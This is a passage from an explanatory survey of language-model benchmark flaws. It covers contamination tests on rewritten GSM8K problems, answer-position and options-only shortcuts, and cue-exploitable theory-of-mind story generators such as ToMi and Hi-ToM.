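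For a controlled test, they took facts from a Wikipedia-based collection and gave each of 17 relations, such as a place's country or an artist's genre, its own sequence of parts of speech. They wrote two sentences for each sequence by hand, had a language model write more, and checked the results. They kept the wording vague (one thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another) so that it would not reveal the subject. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models, the predecessors of Olmo 3, on about 21,600 examples and then altered the sentences. The table shows how often, in per cent, the largest model (13 billion parameters) named the entity from the original fact.

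| Change to the wording | Usual pattern for the subject | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 93 | 56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84 | 50 |

Accuracy barely changed when antonyms reversed the meaning but the sentence pattern stayed the same. It fell by up to 54 points when another subject's pattern was used, and to 13% with random words. Structure without meaning was rarely enough for a correct answer, so the nonsense question about Paris is a poor guide to the typical result. The training data also tied every relation to one pattern, so the experiment shows that models can learn such a link but does not measure how often they learn it from ordinary text.

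The evidence from released models is weaker. Shaib and colleagues took prompts from FlanV2, a training collection built from fixed templates, and replaced words with synonyms. When classifying the sentiment of short texts, OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 85% with familiar templates and 48% with others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both. But the researchers did not know exactly which templates went with which examples in training, so they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it. A lightly reworded prompt tends to do better if the original worked than if it failed, whatever the cause, so this method produces part of the gap by itself. The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, and they tested no reasoning models.

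### The position of the right option

In a multiple-choice test, a model may prefer a certain letter or place in the list. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answered 50 questions with 84% accuracy, choosing A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. Its developers asked each question again with the option texts reversed and rotated among the letters, and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose to 92%, but the system still chose D 20 times. Only four of its answers were now wrong, so D was the right answer to at least 16 questions, which explains much of the apparent preference for it.

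A model's score alone cannot show whether it prefers one answer position. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions. On the rest, one guesses at random and the other always picks D. Their expected scores depend on where the right answers are.

| | Spread evenly | 40% at D | All at A | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Always picks D | 70 | 76 | 60 | 100 |

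When the right answers are spread evenly across the four positions, the two models get the same score. Moving the right answer to each position in turn reveals the difference, because the second model scores 60% in the first three positions and 100% in the fourth. Alternatively, a question can count as solved only if the model gets it right in all four positions. Both models then score about 60%, the share of questions they can answer without guessing.

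The preference raises a model's score only when the right answers are unevenly spread across positions, which is a real risk when language models write the tests. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models from the Llama family often put the right answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended towards B, and nearly all models underused D.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the right answer in each position from A to D on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, and recorded the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, had a gap of 57 points when the prompt contained five solved examples and 15 points when it contained none. Asking it to think step by step, without examples, cut the gap to 5 points. For GPT-5.2 the gap was between 2 and 8 points, depending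 on the prompt. DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 8 points when it answered directly and 1.5 when it reasoned first. Li and colleagues conclude that models with extended reasoning are nearly immune to position bias. That seems right for English, but GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning had a gap of 21 points in Chinese, even when asked to think step by step.

The effect may also be larger when there are more options. *ABCD* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, many models scored highest with the options in their original order, and small changes in the right answer's position lowered scores substantially. *ABCD* attributes this to reliance on position. Contamination could produce the same pattern if the models had seen the questions during training with the options in their original order.

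### Answering without the question

The content of the options can also reveal the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 39% accuracy on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. A language model wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, which probably made them easier to tell from the right ones.

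Removing such cues is hard. Models given just the options in a prompt do worse on GoldenSwag, a corrected version of the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag, than on the original. But the fine-tuned classifier did better, scoring 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026) reports a similar problem with length and wording. In its first draft, the right option was the longest in over 55% of the questions, and "always" appeared only in wrong options. After the designers lengthened 136 wrong options, the right one was still the longest in 43% of questions. They replaced "always" with words such as "invariably", but these too appeared only in wrong options.

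Answering without the question is not always a shortcut, though. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options of questions from three benchmarks. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes used shallow tricks, such as choosing the only number with a 5 in it, but more often they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or inferred the missing question. When they tried to infer an ARC question, their guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered wrongly. Inferring a question takes knowledge of the subject, although memory of the test could also help. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues treat it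 as soft evidence.

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, turned this distinction into an automatic check. It flags an item only if models pick the right option without seeing the question and fail to infer what the question was. By this stricter standard, 21% of the items in one benchmark had shortcuts. The language model that compared the inferred questions with the originals agreed with human judges in 82% of cases.

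Answer options can raise models' scores on medical exam questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 12 models 2,576 questions with and without options. Average accuracy was 82.3% with options and 50.9% without. Guessing explains part of the gap, since a model that knows 50.9% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would score about 63%. The other 19 points must come from help that the options give, such as prompting recall or allowing elimination, and perhaps from sensible free answers being marked wrong because they differ from the official one.

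The strongest models could also reconstruct about a quarter of the questions from the options alone, and may have done so by remembering the questions or by inferring them. But most of their correct answers were to questions they could not reconstruct, so Nananukul and Kejriwal reasonably conclude that familiarity with the questions does not explain most of the score.

The simplest remedy is to withhold the options and have a language model compare the free-form answer with the official one. On hard MATH problems, Chandak and colleagues found that this grading agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based check of the answers (0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement), while multiple-choice scoring agreed poorly (0.26). The method works only for questions with one clearly correct answer. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) keeps the options but combines those from several questions into one list,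 and the model being tested must match an option to each question. Testers can then delete some right answers to check whether the model detects that they are missing.

### Word counts that predict answers

Options-only tests do not apply to benchmarks that offer the same answers for every item, such as "true" and "false". In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) examined 19 benchmarks of this kind, covering causal, moral, legal and spatial reasoning among other subjects. One was CLadder, which generates questions about cause and effect. The researchers recorded which words and word pieces each item contained, singly and in neighbouring pairs, and measured its readability and variety of vocabulary. They then trained logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, on part of each benchmark and tested it on the rest.

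Because the benchmarks had different numbers of possible answers, they measured success with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

Guessing gives a kappa of 0 and perfect prediction gives 1. With two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.2 means 60% accuracy and 0.6 means 80%. The classifiers exceeded 0.2 on 9 of the 19 benchmarks. They exceeded 0.6 on the legal task Corporate Lobbying and on SpaceNLI, which tests inferences about space. Chandak and colleagues' options-only classifier has a kappa of 0.19 on MMLU and 0.34 on MMLU-Pro, so MMLU-Pro is more predictable despite having more options. A low kappa does not show that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, since counts of words and word pairs miss many other cues, such as the order of events in a generated story.

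### Whether models use the cues

A language model may not use a cue even when the cue predicts the answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of cue use by comparing language models' accuracy on items that their classifiers got right and items that the classifiers got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the predictable items, though the statistical evidence was only moderate and those items may also be easier. The researchers acknowledge that establishing whether models use the cues would require experiments that change them.

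Srikanth and Rudinger ran such an experiment on language inference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022). They took items that a partial-input classifier had labelled correctly and edited the part hidden from the classifier so that the correct label changed and the cue pointed to the wrong answer. Models trained on complete items still used the edited text and could override the cue, even though their training data contained many such cues. A classifier that sees only part of each item has to rely on cues, so its success is weak evidence of what a model does with the whole item.

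This objection does not apply to HANS, where the models saw both sentences and followed the heuristics to the wrong answer, or to tests that move the right option and find that accuracy changes. In both, as in Pfungst's experiments, the cue no longer goes with the right answer. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended Srikanth and Rudinger's approach to more tasks and datasets and found that models trained on complete items sometimes rely on partial cues, depending on the task and the data. A reassuring result on one benchmark therefore does not show that models avoid partial cues on others, and each benchmark needs its own experiment.

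## GSM8K rewritten with new names and numbers

The simplest kind of randomised test changes the details of a benchmark that models may have been trained on. Once the numbers in a question have changed, a memorised answer no longer helps. The benchmark usually used is GSM8K, which has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

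### Turning a problem into a template

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates. One problem concerns a collection of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, plus a new tube of bouncy balls that brings the total to 62 toys. The tube must have held 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14 balls. In simplified wording, but with the researchers' ranges for the numbers, a generator for this problem could look like this:

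```
{name} has {x} building blocks, {y} stuffed animals and
{z} stacking rings. After buying a tube of bouncy balls,
{name} has {total} toys. How many balls did the tube hold?
```

x, y, z = random whole numbers from 5 to 100
answer  = random whole number from 85 to 200
total   = x + y + z + answer
```

One run might produce a problem in which Maya has 40 blocks, 25 animals and 60 rings, and 235 toys after her purchase, so the answer is 110 balls. Another might give Tom 72 blocks, 18 animals, 33 rings and a total of 270 toys, so the answer is 147. Because the program picks the answer before it calculates the total, the number of balls is never negative. Other problems need other constraints. If friends split a bill equally, for example, the bill has to be divisible by the number of friends for the answer to be a whole number.

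Templates are easy to get wrong, so Mirzadeh and colleagues checked automatically that each one gave the original answer when filled with the original numbers, and read ten random versions of each problem. They also rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved.

If a model does worse on the new problems than on the old ones, the gap can have three parts:

gap = c·(m − a) + (a − b) + sampling error.

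The first term, c(m − a), is the contamination gap. It is the amount by which memorisation raises the score on the original problems when the model has memorised a share c of them and answers those with accuracy m instead of its true accuracy a. The second term, a − b, is the difficulty gap, where b is the model's true accuracy on the new problems. A model that has never seen the benchmark will still have a difficulty gap if the new problems are harder, so only the contamination gap is evidence of memorisation.

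### GSM1K: new problems of the same difficulty

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tried to make new problems as difficult as those in GSM8K. People wrote the problems without any help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to match their estimated number of steps. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed a check in which a second person had to reach the same answer independently, and 1,375 passed a final audit. The researchers then removed more problems so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, leaving 1,205.

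People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two language models that predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, but this is weak evidence that the sets are equally difficult, because models that old solve very few word problems.

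The largest gaps were about 8 percentage points. With more than 1,200 questions in each set, chance alone would rarely produce a gap above four points, so the largest are probably real. Models from the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models of the time showed little or no gap. Even the affected models could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6 points lower on them but still solved over half.

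To look for signs of memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test set. For a problem of c characters (not the c above) made up of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the measure is

(1/c) · Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens).

Models that assigned the test set a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Of all the models, Mixtral-8x22B assigned the test set the lowest probability and its instruction-tuned version assigned it the highest, yet their gaps were similar. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model trained with synthetic data about solution steps, had one of the largest gaps but assigned the test set a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had small gaps but assigned it a fairly high probability, and their published training data did contain a few GSM8K problems.

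Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained on data resembling GSM8K or picked the version of a model that scored best on it. Either could raise a score even if no test questions had leaked. The similar training data would be close to the semantic duplicates found in Olmo 3's data. GSM1K is therefore better evidence that some scores were inflated than it is for any particular cause.

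New problems can leak too, so the researchers kept GSM1K private at first. They promised to publish it once three independent open models scored above 95% on it, or in June 2025, whichever came first. A template can still produce new versions after others leak, but they are all the same problem with different names and numbers.

### GSM-Symbolic: fifty versions of each problem

Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 problems from each template, making 50 test sets of 100 problems each. They tested 25 models. The table shows accuracy in per cent for six of them, with the standard deviation across the 50 sets in brackets. The last column shows accuracy on versions of the problems with an irrelevant clause added.

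| Model | Original 100 | New versions | With irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 (3.6) | 11.2 |
| Mathstral-7B | 80 | 74.0 (3.5) | 20.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 (3.4) | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-27B | 92 | 88.3 (2.6) | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 (1.9) | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 (1.8) | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasised how much a model's score varied between sets. Phi-3.5-mini's scores on its best and worst sets were about 15 points apart, although every set required the same reasoning. Most models also did better on the original problems than on a typical new set, which Mirzadeh and colleagues thought could be due to contamination. They hypothesised more broadly that the models were imitating solutions from their training data and could not reason logically.

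Changing only the names had less effect than changing only the numbers. Memorised answers would explain this, since the old answer stays correct when only the names change, but so would harder arithmetic in the questions with new numbers.

The spread in scores across the 50 sets is weaker evidence than it looks. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR Blogposts re-analysis by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, treats each answer as a biased coin flip, correct with probability p. A score on N questions then has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 4 points for 80% accuracy on 100 questions. Across 50 sets, the best and worst scores would typically be about 18 points apart, a wider gap than Phi-3.5-mini's. Real scores vary less than this because a model solves some templates nearly always and others almost never.

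In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that coin flips are the wrong standard, because someone who understands a grade-school problem should solve it every time, whatever the people in it are called. This is a fair point about reliability, but it doesn't make the comparison between old and new problems any more precise, because the score on the original 100 problems is a single draw with its own sampling error.

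### How much of the drop is left

The re-analysis in ICLR Blogposts tested each of the 25 models separately and found that only three did significantly worse on the new versions, while one did significantly better. It found weak evidence of a general decline when it considered several models together. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops they reported are not significant under the re-analysis's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions.

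Even that count is uncertain. For five base models, the published average and standard deviation on the new problems are identical to those of the instruction-tuned version, which looks like a copying error. Two of the four significant differences, including the only improvement, involve these base models.

If the original problems are treated as a 51st set, the published figures can also be used to measure how unusual each model's score on them is. Phi-2's score is 3.3 standard deviations above its average on the new sets, which is hard to attribute to chance. The gap is 1.7 or 1.8 standard deviations for Mathstral, Phi-3.5-mini and o1-preview, which is suggestive at best, and about zero for GPT-4o.

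A real drop in accuracy could still occur because the new problems are harder. The toy template cannot produce the original problem, because 14 balls and 62 toys are outside its ranges, and the replacement numbers are larger. The re-analysis estimated how often two models would get all three calculations right with these ranges and with smaller ones that include the original numbers. The larger numbers lowered this estimate by 4.5 points for Phi-3.5-mini, not far from its overall drop of 5.9, but by less than one point for Llama-3-8B. This is only one template, and others may have better ranges.

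To see whether arithmetic errors explained the decline, Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in Gemma2-9B's answers. The model got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. Over a four-step problem, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, but its accuracy fell by 8. So larger numbers probably explain part of the decline, and how much depends on the model.

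In the most thorough check, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models. Their statistical model gives each template its own baseline difficulty, so it does not treat 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent questions. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant drop.

Adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in a problem gives a measure of their size. The original toy problem comes to 5.1 and Maya's version to 7.1. Across the whole dataset, numbers were larger in the new versions than in the originals. After adjusting for this, four of the eight drops were no longer statistically significant. The size of the numbers stopped mattering when the models wrote Python code and left the arithmetic to the computer.

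For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral, the drop appeared only with the original prompt, and large numbers did not account for it. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned in training. The other models could still be contaminated, since a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach significance with 100 templates. But the results fall far short of showing that language models in general cannot reason.

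### The irrelevant clause

The drop in the last column of the table is far too large to be sampling error, and the re-analysis found it significant for every model. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but Llama-3-8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

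This is better described as a shortcut than as contamination. The numbers in school problems are nearly always needed for the answer, so "use every number" works well on GSM8K but fails when an extra clause adds an irrelevant number. The shortcut was hard to correct in some models. Phi-3-mini, for instance, did no better when given eight solved versions of the same problem that left out the extra clause.

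However, some of these clauses may be ambiguous. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the original items, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. With these clauses, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then screened the clauses and kept only the 117 it judged truly irrelevant, such as a discount for buying 50 or more when the customer buys fewer. It rejected clauses that could reasonably change the answer, such as a statement that an item cost €12 last month. On the remaining problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. A second, more lenient screening gave the same result.

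GPT-4o was the same version that had lost over 30 points in the original test, so progress in the models cannot explain its recovery. The choice of clauses must therefore matter a great deal. A test with 117 problems might miss a loss of a few points, but it is large enough to detect a loss of 30.

However, a language model did the screening for clearly irrelevant clauses, and it may have kept the ones that language models find easy to ignore. Ambiguity also does not explain every published failure. In the kiwi question, there is no clear reason to leave the small kiwis out of the count. In another example, o1-preview cut today's prices by 10% because prices had been lower last year, although the question asked what the customer should pay now.

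### Whether the gap has closed

New names and numbers no longer make much difference to strong models on GSM8K-style problems. GPT-4o had almost no gap between the original and rewritten problems in 2024, and all three models in the 2026 repeat handled the ordinary new versions well. There is less evidence on harder problems, and the Zero-CoT Probe's results on MATH were mixed. Długosz and colleagues did not test recent models.

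A contaminated model can score as well on new problems as on GSM8K, because a leak adds little if the model can already solve the problems. Zhang and colleagues described a possible case in 2024. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no gap between its GSM8K and GSM1K scores, and they thought it more likely that the model could solve the problems without the leak than that Mistral had kept the data clean for this model alone. Grade-school problems are therefore now a poor test for contamination in leading models.

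New numbers also do little to offset practice on similar problems. A model that has practised thousands of toy-counting problems will be just as well prepared for the problem about Maya's toys as for the original. Nwadike and colleagues, however, suggest that using many controlled variants, as GSM-Symbolic does, reduces reliance on narrow training as well as on leaked items.

### BeyondBench: algorithmic problems without an original

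*BeyondBench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, drops the original benchmark altogether and generates puzzles and calculations from scratch. It has 44 tasks in three suites:

- The easy suite has 29 tasks, such as adding, sorting and counting.
- The medium suite has 5 tasks in 49 variations, which involve continuing number sequences.
- The hard suite has 10 tasks in 68 variations, including Sudoku, colouring graphs, and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs.

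The program calculates the answers to simple problems directly. For puzzles like Sudoku, it runs a constraint solver, which searches for every arrangement that satisfies the rules. It accepts any of these as correct. It also avoids problems whose answers would be too long for the model. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, at about 12 tokens per move, so 8 disks take 255 moves and about 3,060 tokens.

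The designers tested 101 models, 85 of them open. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four closed models, first without tools and then with all tools, including code execution.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.4 → 97.3 | 61.6 → 81.7 | 50.3 → 71.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.7 → 96.1 | 64.4 → 79.7 | 41.4 → 69.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 58.3 → 96.1 | 33.6 → 80.1 | 22.3 → 69.8 |
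| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 → 89.4 | 58.7 → 72.3 | 42.1 → 61.2 |

Tools change neither the problems nor what a model has memorised, so the large gains, especially for GPT-5-nano, suggest that many errors came from carrying out long procedures without tools. GPT-5's reported 12-point lead over the best open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on the hard suite also depends on tools. Without them, GPT-5 scores 9 points below the open model's 59.4%.

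Performance often fell sharply as puzzles grew. Models that solved 80–90% of 4×4 Sudokus solved fewer than 10% of 9×9 ones, and most open models failed the Tower of Hanoi from 6 disks upwards. The small and large puzzles were both freshly generated, so the drop reflects difficulty. It provides some evidence of how far models can follow a procedure, but almost none about whether they memorised other benchmarks.

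*BeyondBench* presents its results partly as evidence against older benchmarks, reporting that models with over 90% on benchmarks like GSM8K reach only about 50% on "equivalent" generated tasks. The tasks are not equivalent, because *BeyondBench* deliberately leaves out word problems and its chart compares the older benchmarks with its hard suite. A model can be good at word problems and bad at large Sudokus without its word-problem score being inflated. On the easy suite, which is closest to GSM8K in difficulty, GPT-OSS-120B scored 93%.

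The claim that the test resists contamination also needs qualifying. The designers calculate that each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible instances, too many to memorise. But for the Tower of Hanoi, that figure counts different peg letters as different instances, although the letters do not change the solution. Another task is to place n queens on an n×n chessboard so that none attacks another, with n between 4 and 12. Any valid arrangement counts, so memorising one for each of the nine board sizes would be enough unless the item fixes some queens in advance.

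Training on problems from the test's own generator can also raise scores. The designers trained five models on 66,000 generated problems and tested them on new ones. Scores rose by 27–38% on the easy and medium suites and by 10–15% on the hard one. The designers take the smaller gain as a sign that the test holds up against such training, and they regard learning a general method as legitimate, but the gains could also come partly from cues that remain despite random sampling.

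The main results all use random seed 42, which sets the problems the program draws. Every model therefore faces the same problems, but anyone with the public software can recreate the test. A tester could measure contamination in later models by comparing their scores on seed 42 with their scores on a new seed at the same settings. The difficulty would be the same on average, so a gap larger than sampling error would point to leaked problems.

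## Theory-of-mind stories: ToM-bAbI, ToMi and the later tests where shortcuts returned

In a false-belief story, the answer depends on who leaves, who comes back and when the object moves, so a generator has to vary the order of events as well as the names and objects. The first large sets of generated stories kept that order fixed, and a few rules about word order could solve them completely. Later generators varied the order of events, but simple rules still do well on several of the tests they produce.

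### ToM-bAbI: rules that make no use of the characters

ToM-bAbI is a group of datasets from 2017 and 2018 that turned the Sally-Anne scene into short texts for testing neural networks. Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, pointed out that all its stories follow one of three sequences. Each begins with two characters entering a room where an object is in some container. What happens next depends on the type of story:

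- In a true-belief story, the first character moves the object to another container while the second is present.
- In a false-belief story, the second character leaves before the move.
- In a second-order false-belief story, the second character leaves before the move, the first leaves after it, and the second comes back.

The generator picks the names, rooms, objects and containers at random and can insert the irrelevant sentence "Phone rang" anywhere. A story of the third type might read:

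1. Nora entered the kitchen.
2. Felix entered the kitchen.
3. The lemon is in the blue box.
4. Felix exited the kitchen.
5. Nora moved the lemon to the green basket.
6. Nora exited the kitchen.
7. Felix entered the kitchen.

Felix has come back and seen where the lemon is, so he will look in the green basket. Nora left before he returned, so she expects him to look in the blue box. Le and colleagues wrote four rules that give these answers without using either name.

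| Question | Word that triggers the rule | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | "beginning" | First place given for the lemon | Blue box (line 3) |
| Reality | "really" | Last place given for the lemon | Green basket (line 5) |
| First-order belief | "look" | Last place given before the last "exited" | Green basket (line 5) |
| Second-order belief | "think" | Last place given before the first "exited" | Blue box (line 3) |

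If nobody exits after the line that introduces the object, both belief rules give the last place instead. A short program with these rules gets 100% of the ToM-bAbI questions right.

The rule works only because the stories are regular. If this one ended at line 5 and the question was where Nora would look, the rule would give the blue box, because the only "exited" comes before the move. The right answer is the green basket, because Nora moved the lemon herself. ToM-bAbI has no such questions about the character who stayed.

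The 2018 paper that introduced the larger dataset reported that neural networks failed its theory-of-mind tasks. Le and colleagues later trained three kinds of network that scored 100% on an easier version and 91–95% on a harder one. They could not explain why their results differed from the earlier ones, though they suspected that they had tuned their networks more thoroughly. Most of the remaining errors were on memory questions, because in a long story the object's first location could fall outside what a network could store. Both the early failures and the later successes are weak evidence about theory of mind, because four rules that ignore the characters do better than any of the networks.

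### ToMi: randomising the order of events

Le and colleagues then built a new dataset, ToMi, with four fixes. The old generator used a separate program for each type of story, which left clues to the type. For instance, any story without the word "exited" had to be a true-belief story. ToMi uses one random program that tracks each character's beliefs to determine the story's type, then discards the story if it already has enough of that type. This procedure, called rejection sampling, yields equal numbers of the three types.

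The second repair added distractors. A third character may enter and leave, and up to two sentences may say that someone likes or hates an object or container. This makes the number of times a container appears in the story less useful for predicting the answer.

Le and colleagues also varied the order of the actions. Their generator may put a character's exit before or after the object is moved, and in longer stories it puts the object's move and two changes of room in random order. A character who leaves may come back to the same room or enter a different one. The questions can be about either main character, so a model can no longer succeed by always answering as if the question were about the one who left.

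The last repair concerns scoring. ToM-bAbI has one question per story, so a network can do well on reality questions and badly on belief questions without anyone seeing that it gives the object's real location every time. ToMi has six questions about every story: one on reality, one on memory, and a first-order and a second-order question about each of the two characters. A story counts as solved only if all six answers are right. Le and colleagues call the share of solved stories joint accuracy:

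Acc_J(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ_{s∈S} Π_{q∈Q_s} 1(â_q = a_q).

Here S is the set of stories, Q_s is the set of questions about story s, a_q is the correct answer and â_q is the model's answer. The indicator 1(…) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a single mistake makes the product for that story zero.

The table shows the results in per cent. The last two columns cover only the questions where a character's belief is false.

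| | ToM-bAbI, harder version | ToMi, average | ToMi, joint | First-order false belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rules | 100 | 77.5 | 36.5 | – | – |
| Memory network | 90.7 | 77.2 | 44.3 | 13 | 17 |
| Relation network | 94.4 | 86.0 | 57.4 | 10 | 18 |
| Recurrent entity network | 94.9 | 90.6 | 66.8 | 55 | 37 |

The relation network scored 10% on false-belief questions, where guessing between the two containers in the story would give 50%. It therefore nearly always chose the wrong container, presumably the object's real location. Its average was still 86%, because the real location is the right answer to most of the other questions. The recurrent entity network, which keeps a running record of the state of the world, did better but still failed most second-order false-belief questions.

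Le and colleagues noted that a more elaborate set of rules could solve ToMi too, but that such rules would have to take the characters into account. They defined theory of mind as reasoning about another agent, so their criterion for a sound test was that nobody could solve it without information about that agent.

### Wrong labels and a narrow range of stories

ToMi also has problems that a check for cues does not reveal. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, found that many stories do not make clear which room a container is in. In one story, Ethan sees an object in a basket in the front yard and goes to the kitchen. Oliver then moves the object to another container. According to the answer key, Ethan thinks it is still in the basket. In a survey of 20 people, 80% agreed when the object was a hat and the new container a box, but only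 20% agreed when they were an apple and a pantry. The generator had combined random nouns without accounting for their meaning, and a pantry is normally in the kitchen, where Ethan would have seen the apple arrive.

Some of the second-order questions also had wrong answers in the key. Sclar and colleagues corrected these and added sentences giving the location of each container. The faults make older results on the original data harder to interpret. For example, GPT-4 scored 70–73% on a sample of ToMi questions in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023), but some of its "errors" may have been reasonable answers.

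Training on ToMi also produced narrow skills. Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 on 6,000 examples, and it then answered 98.5% of ToMi questions correctly. They tested it on three new kinds of story made from the same basic actions, such as stories that joined two false-belief episodes or added a third active character, and it scored 51%, 68% and 32%. GPT-4, without this training, scored 58%, 62% and 97%. ToMi randomised the order of events, but only within a small set of possible stories, so a model trained on thousands of them did not need to learn anything that would apply outside that set.

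### Longer stories, conversations and a search for hard cases

Three later tests were meant to be harder. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) has questions up to the fourth order, such as where Ann thinks Bob thinks Carl thinks Dora thinks the pear is. Its stories have one to three chapters. In each chapter, a group of characters enters a room and then leaves one at a time, and each may move an object before leaving. In half the stories, characters later make false claims, publicly or privately, about where objects are. The model also receives a list of assumptions, including that characters trust a speaker who left the room after they did.

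Hi-ToM's designers found that the correct container's position was spread fairly evenly through the story, with 19% to 29% of cases in each quarter. They concluded that this removed the position bias of earlier tests. The spread does rule out a shortcut like "always pick the last container", but the answer could still be easy to find from its position relative to some event, such as the first exit. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) still uses Hi-ToM as one of its tests, with 15 answer options per question, so guessing is right less than 7% of the time.

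FANToM, also from 2023, replaces narrated actions with conversations that people join and leave. Someone who is away misses what the others say, and the questions are about who knows what.

ExploreToM goes furthest in automating the search for difficult stories. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, wrote a program with a set of possible actions, each of which updates the world and everyone's beliefs about it. People can enter, leave, move things, change them (by salting an apple, for instance) and tell each other about it. A person may also watch in secret, or be present but distracted. The program builds stories a few actions at a time and prefers to extend those with the lowest value of

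f(s) = g(s) + h(s),

where g(s) is a chosen language model's accuracy on questions about the story so far, and h(s) estimates how unlikely the story is to end up with the required features, such as a given number of people. This is a version of A*, a standard search algorithm. On the hardest groups of stories it found, GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0%. A human checker agreed with the program on 99% of 100 answers.

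The same project showed why a generator needs to search for difficult stories. When Sclar and colleagues generated stories at random from ToMi's basic actions, at least 78% contained no question on which the characters' beliefs differed. A model could answer every question about those stories by tracking the object. But this kind of search selects stories that one particular model gets wrong, and a simple rule that the model doesn't use may still get them right.

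### An audit of eight datasets

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Hi-ToM. It scored higher on third- and fourth-order questions (over 95%) than on first- and second-order ones (89.5%), and its written reasoning was incoherent. This made them suspicious, so they audited eight theory-of-mind datasets with two tests.

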